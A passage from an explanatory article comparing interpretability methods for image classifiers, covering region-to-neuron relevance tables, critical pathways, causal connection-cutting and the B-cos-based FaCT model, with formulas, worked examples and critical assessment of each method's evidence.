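This is a large improvement, although the workers still wrongly blamed the border more than a quarter of the time. People who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance but reported the highest confidence. The workers knew which feature to look for, and those in the first group saw example photographs as well as maps, so it is unclear how much the filtered maps alone helped.

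The study supports the explanation as a whole, including how people interpret it. It does not test whether the pixels marked for each neuron caused that neuron to activate, which would require covering those pixels and measuring the neuron's activation.

### From a region back to its neurons

Concept relevance propagation starts with a neuron and finds its regions. Gibaru and Nyiri reverse the direction and ask which neurons carry the evidence from a given region. Imagine a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each part of the photograph. If $\mu_k$ is neuron $k$'s relevance to the class and $s_k(M)$ the share of it that ends up in region $M$, the entry is

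$$\mu_k^M=\mu_k\,s_k(M)$$

Each row shows the result of concept relevance propagation for one neuron, and its entries add up to that neuron's relevance. Each column shows how much each neuron contributes to the relevance of one region, such as a dog's head, and its entries add up to the region's relevance as long as the table includes every neuron in the layer. Filling in a column takes one extra forward pass.

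They applied this to 200 photographs of cats and dogs in which other researchers had marked the animal's head and outline. The following results are medians for VGG-16 with the positive-only rule. The head covered 21% of the picture and carried 42% of the class score. Half of the head's evidence passed through 24 of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer (conv5_3). The ten neurons that carried the most evidence from the head drew 76% of their evidence from it. Only three of those ten were also among the top ten for the body.

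The 76% is well above the 51% we would expect from neurons whose evidence was spread like the whole map, but some of that gap comes from how the neurons were selected. Ranking them by how much evidence they draw from the head favours those that draw a large share of their evidence there. A high share also doesn't establish specialisation, because a neuron can have one just by being active at the head's position, whatever it responded to.

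The figures also depend on the rule. With a rule that also gives some weight to negative contributions, it took 31 neurons to account for half of the head's evidence. The positive-only rule ranks the pixels alike for the top two classes, so the table for the runner-up would probably have been similar.

Gibaru and Nyiri state that the shares are "not a causal test of the units". The shares account exactly for the relevance that the chosen rule assigns, which links neurons to regions precisely but does not show whether the output depends on those neurons. Removing the 24 neurons, and then 24 equally active ones for comparison, would help to determine whether it does.

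### Critical pathways

Concept relevance propagation filters only one layer of the network. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) restricted every layer at once to the units that mattered most for one photograph.

Earlier researchers had looked for such a pathway by pruning, searching for the smallest set of units that reproduces the network's output on its own. Khakzar and colleagues showed that this can select units that did not contribute to the original decision. Suppose the score is $A+D$, where $D=\max(0,\,2-A)$ and $A=2$. Then $D$ is 0 and the whole score of 2 comes from $A$. If we remove $A$ by setting it to 0, $D$ rises to 2 and the score stays the same. A pruning method could therefore keep $D$ and discard $A$.

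To see how bad this can get, they designed a pruning method to find such cases. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about 69% of the units it kept in VGG-16 had originally been inactive. For a published pruning method with its usual settings, the share was about 8%, but it was higher when that method started from a random point.

Their alternative is to select units by their contribution to the output. One version uses the activation times the gradient, and the other approximates the Shapley value by adding up gradients while the activation grows from zero:

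$$c_j=a_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial\Phi(\alpha a_j)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha$$

where $\Phi$ is the output. Both give zero to any unit that is off. After ranking all the units in the network together, Khakzar and colleagues keep the top few per cent and freeze the rest at the values they had for this photograph. The frozen units still affect the output but pass no gradient. The gradient through the remaining units is the attribution map, which they call the pathway gradient.

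Freezing units has the advantage of keeping the gradient constant in some region around the photograph. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between them. Since the frozen units can no longer switch on or off, and all the selected ones are active, the restricted network is exactly linear in that region. The proof doesn't guarantee that the region is large enough to matter in practice.

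The maps changed when Khakzar and colleagues randomised the weights of a ResNet-50. In retraining tests on two sets of photographs, the maps did far better than the same calculations applied directly to pixels, and about as well as Grad-CAM. They scored best after smoothing, but Song and colleagues later found that blurring improves scores on this test without adding any information about the network.

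Because the neurons are selected by contribution, it is reasonable to say that the output depends on them, at least approximately. The tests also suggest that the combined map marks useful pixels. But the map mixes all the neurons in the pathway, so it cannot show which pixels drove a particular neuron or what that neuron detects. Khakzar and colleagues visualised the top neuron in the last convolutional layer separately. It appeared to respond to the eye in a photograph of a bird, which is encouraging but only a single example.

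### Cutting connections and measuring the effect

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2024), Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues measure neurons' influence directly, by changing the network, instead of estimating it. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they cut its connection to a chosen class and record how the class score changes on each photograph in a set from that class. A t-test then checks whether the average change differs from zero by more than chance would explain. A neuron counts as critical if cutting its connection lowers the score, and as harmful if cutting it raises the score. They then repeat the process layer by layer towards the input, cutting each neuron's connections to the critical neurons in the layer above.

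A significance test can select neurons that have little or no effect. At the 5% threshold that Ahmad and colleagues use, about 26 of 512 neurons would pass by chance even if none had a real effect, and with enough photographs, neurons with tiny effects would pass too. Ahmad and colleagues also rank neurons by effect size, which is more informative.

In four networks trained on ImageNet, masking fewer than 20% of the critical neurons made accuracy on the chosen class collapse, averaged over ten classes. Half of the critical neurons amounted to at most 3.8% of a network's neurons. This is direct evidence that the networks depend on these neurons to recognise the chosen class. However, the test did not measure the effect on other classes, so some of the neurons may be general edge or colour detectors that every class needs.

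Ahmad and colleagues also repeated the search 1,000 times, weakening the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them. At least 98% of the neurons found in any run appeared in every run. Such agreement is to be expected in the last layer, because the class score there is a weighted sum, so halving a connection halves its effect on every photograph and leaves the t-test result unchanged.

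They make a map by applying the critical filters to the activations from the layer below and enlarging the result to the size of the picture, without a backward pass. Adding slight noise to the photograph changed these maps much less than those of other methods, probably in part because the list of neurons was fixed for the whole class. Covering the marked regions of ImageNet photographs affected the prediction only about as much as covering the regions marked by the other methods.

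Of the methods for existing networks described here, this one gives the strongest evidence that the output depends on the chosen neurons. But that dependence is averaged over a class, so a neuron that is critical for wolves in general may be inactive for a particular photograph of a wolf. The maps show where a neuron responded, at the coarse resolution of its layer, but not which pixels caused the response. An analyst still has to name the feature by eye.

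### A network built to be explained

All these methods explain networks that were not designed to be explained. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the network so that its scores divide exactly into contributions from internal concepts, which in turn divide exactly into contributions from pixels.

The first change is to replace ordinary layers with B-cos layers. These have no biases, and a unit with weights $w$ of length 1 computes

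$$y=(w\cdot x)\,\big|\cos(w,x)\big|^{B-1}$$

where $\cos(w,x)$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and $B$ sets how strongly a poor match reduces the output. For any one photograph, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts as a weighted sum. A stack of such layers is also a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the photograph.

The second change is to insert a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer. It rewrites the activations at each position as a combination of at most 16, 32 or 64 concepts, depending on the network and layer, out of a list of 8,192 or 16,384. The layers above receive only this reconstruction, so nothing can influence the score without passing through the concepts. For class $c$, the score is then

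$$L_c=\sum_k C_k^c,\qquad C_k^c=\sum_p r_k^c(p)$$

where $C_k^c$ is the contribution of concept $k$ and $r_k^c(p)$ the part of it that comes from pixel $p$. In one photograph of a school bus, for example, a concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score.

Pixel contributions can sum exactly to a unit's output and still differ from the output lost when a pixel is removed. For example, a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8, pixels of 4 and 3, and $B=2$ has a weighted sum of 4.8 and a cosine of 0.96. Its output is 4.608, and each pixel contributes 2.304. Setting the first pixel to zero also lowers the cosine to 0.8, so the output falls by 2.688, to 1.92.

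Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by removing concepts in order of contribution, using eight photographs from each of 50 classes. The score fell more steeply than when they ranked the same concepts by gradients or by a common sampling method. In the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few removals because of a handful of concepts that were active in every photograph and probably encode an average activation. These concepts are necessary for the score but do not explain why the network chose one label over another. When the researchers protected them from removal, ranking by contribution still did best.

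They also used the contributions to examine why the network had labelled a photograph of basketball "volleyball", since a pixel map did not show the reason. The concepts for a ball, sports shirts and limbs had contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores, while a few others had contributed to only one.

Adding the autoencoder to a B-cos network lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points and added less than 0.2 milliseconds per picture. A larger drawback is that FaCT explains only B-cos networks with autoencoders added. To explain a VGG-16 already in use, an engineer would have to replace it with a B-cos network and train an autoencoder for each layer of interest, and the explanations would then describe the replacement rather than the VGG-16. Autoencoders trained with different settings also found somewhat different concepts, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76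 on a scale where 1 means identical.

Within such a network, FaCT gives the strongest link from the score to a concept and from the concept to the pixels, supported by deletion tests on the concepts but not on the pixels. But it does not guarantee that people can tell what a concept represents. In one study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as much easier to interpret than the channels of a B-cos network, but they still gave some concepts low ratings. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried naming concepts automatically, choosing the best of three suggestions for each, a concept they had described as "limbs" was named "flexible".
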